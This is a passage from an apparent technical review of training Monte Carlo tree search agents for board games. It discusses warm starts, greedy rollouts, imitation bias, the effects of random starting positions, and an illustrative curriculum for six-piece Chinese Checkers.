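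Wang and colleagues trained eight programs of each kind on 6-by-6 versions of Othello, Connect Four and Gobang, a game of getting four stones in a row. In Gobang, the standard programs averaged about −100 Elo points after 100 rounds, and most kinds of warm-started program averaged about 50. That gap corresponds to a score of about 70% for the warm-started programs against the standard ones, although the warm start changed only 250 of the 5,000 training games. In Othello, rollouts alone made no difference. Mixing rollouts, RAVE and the network's estimate worked best in all three games, but they describe the overall gains as moderate. The benefit might also shrink with more training, since 5,000 games is a short run.

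Random rollouts would be useless on the 49-slot Chinese Checkers board because they would almost never finish. Greedy rollouts would finish, and they would be fast enough to use. At the speeds Liu and colleagues report, 175 greedy rollouts would take about 4 seconds of processor time per move on average, compared with about 11 seconds for their normal search. RAVE would probably help less than in Gobang, because many hops become possible only after another piece has moved into place.

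Liu and colleagues warm-started their two-stage agent by training it to imitate the greedy player, which may also have biased it towards greedy moves.

The search formula shows how such a bias could survive self-play. Suppose imitation has left a backward move with a probability of 0.1%. With their settings, the bonus for a move that the search hasn't tried yet is at most

3.5 · 0.001 · √175 ≈ 0.05.

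If another move has an average value of 0.2, the search will never try the backward move, and so will never find that it wins. The random noise that Liu and colleagues add to the probabilities can make the search try the move, but only at the first step. The search would usually miss a plan that needs two unusual moves in a row, which may be why the agent rarely played such plans.

Greedy rollouts would carry less of this risk. They would affect only the value estimates, and only for a few rounds, so the network would never learn to copy greedy moves directly.

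Karki suggests combining self-play with supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) for another reason, to make the agent harder to exploit. His agents learned to play on small Chinese Checkers boards from scratch, but an opponent designed to exploit them could still lead them into mistakes, sometimes in positions from their own training data. His small boards have been solved, so the correct answers are known, but on the 49-slot board a designer would have to use an imperfect teacher such as the greedy player.

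### When the starting positions are wrong

Changing where games start can also hurt training. Liu and colleagues trained two networks to imitate the greedy player, each on 100 batches of 15,000 new games. One trained only on games that began from the normal position, and the other only on games that began with all twelve pieces in random places. When the two played each other, the network trained on normal starts won more than 80% of the games.

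The other network often chose clearly poor moves, although its teacher had always made the move that gained the most ground. Liu and colleagues say this happened because most random arrangements look nothing like positions in a real game, and because there are so many arrangements that the network's skill depended heavily on which ones it happened to be trained on.

The one benefit of random starts was that they stopped the network from memorising a few common games, so Liu and colleagues kept them for the imitation stage but not for self-play.

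They also tried a milder change, in which each player begins with three random moves from the normal position. This is sensible because three random moves add variety without leading far from real play. The network that won 77 of 100 games against the greedy player had trained partly on such games, while a network trained without them won 67. With only 100 games each, that difference could easily be due to chance.

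This experiment suggests that starting positions should resemble real ones, particularly in the later stages of a curriculum. It doesn't count against curricula in general, because the losing network never trained on the normal start. The Generals.io curriculum, by contrast, ends with the full game. Tsai and colleagues start half of their games from the normal position and take the other starts from the program's own games and searches.

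### A curriculum for Chinese Checkers

The same approach could work on the 49-slot board with six pieces a side. The following plan is an illustration, and no experimental results support it.

In the easiest starting positions, each player is one move from winning. Suppose Blue has five pieces home, the gap is in the middle of the corner's front row, and the sixth piece is one step behind it. If Red's pieces are far away, Blue has 16 legal moves, and one of them wins. Four others fill the gap with a piece that was already home, which opens another gap. A random player has a 1 in 16 chance of winning immediately, compared with about one win per 40 million moves in ordinary random play. With 175 simulations, the search could try each move about ten times and find the winning one by applying the rules.

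If both players always start one move from home, the player to move always wins, so the network could predict +1 regardless of the position. A better first stage starts each player one or two moves from home, chosen at random. The player to move should then win in three of the four combinations and lose only when it needs two moves and its opponent needs one, so the network has to compare the two sides to predict the result.

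In the time the 2019 program needed for 180 full games, it could play about 2,000 of these four-move games, nearly all with a real winner. But this stage should be short, because each player has only ten positions exactly one move from home (by the earlier count of moves out of a packed corner), and a network could soon memorise them all.

The search would then have something to build on. Winning from two moves away takes a move by Blue, a reply by Red and another move by Blue. With 16 options each time, that makes 4,096 sequences, far too many for 175 simulations. A network that already recognises positions one move from home makes most of this search unnecessary, because Blue only has to find a first move that leads to one. Each stage can extend the range in the same way:

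| Stage | Moves each player needs to get home | Source of the starting positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | Filled corners, with moves taken back |
| 2 | 2–4 | Filled corners, with moves taken back |
| 3 | 3–8 | Late positions from greedy games |
| 4 | 6–14 | Middle positions from greedy games |
| 5 | About 22 | The normal start |

To make positions for the first two stages, the designer places both players' pieces in their goal corners and takes back a few moves for each side. This resembles a reverse curriculum, a method other researchers developed for tasks such as teaching a robot arm to put a ring on a peg. West and colleagues argue that the method doesn't suit games, because a game can end in many ways that nobody knows in advance and no legal moves lead out of a finished game. Neither objection is serious in Chinese Checkers, because a winning player always fills the same corner and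 the designer can take moves back even if the rules wouldn't let a player do so.

Taking back many random moves would scatter the pieces and produce unrealistic positions like those that hurt the network in the 2019 experiment. The later stages therefore start from positions in games between greedy players, which are quick to generate. The network would use these games only for starting positions and would not learn to copy the greedy players' moves. The games lack some formations that stronger players would build, so the program would have to learn those in the last stage.

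The first two stages of this plan would teach the program to finish quickly, but it would learn almost nothing about blocking or breaking up bridges until the third or fourth. In Chinese Checkers, players who are nearly home have already passed each other and can no longer block or use each other's pieces. The Generals.io curriculum doesn't have this weakness, because two players whose bases are four steps apart still fight each other from the first move.

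Games against a random opponent can be a poor test for moving to the next stage, because under the 2019 rules that opponent could stop Blue from winning just by leaving a piece in its starting corner. The designer could instead use the looser win rule of Ahmad and colleagues or test against the greedy player. The greedy player would be much harder to beat, so the early stages might have to require fewer wins.

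In the last stage, most games should begin from the normal starting position, as real games do. Keeping a small share of endgame starts would be an easy precaution against the kind of setback West and colleagues saw when their schedule changed.
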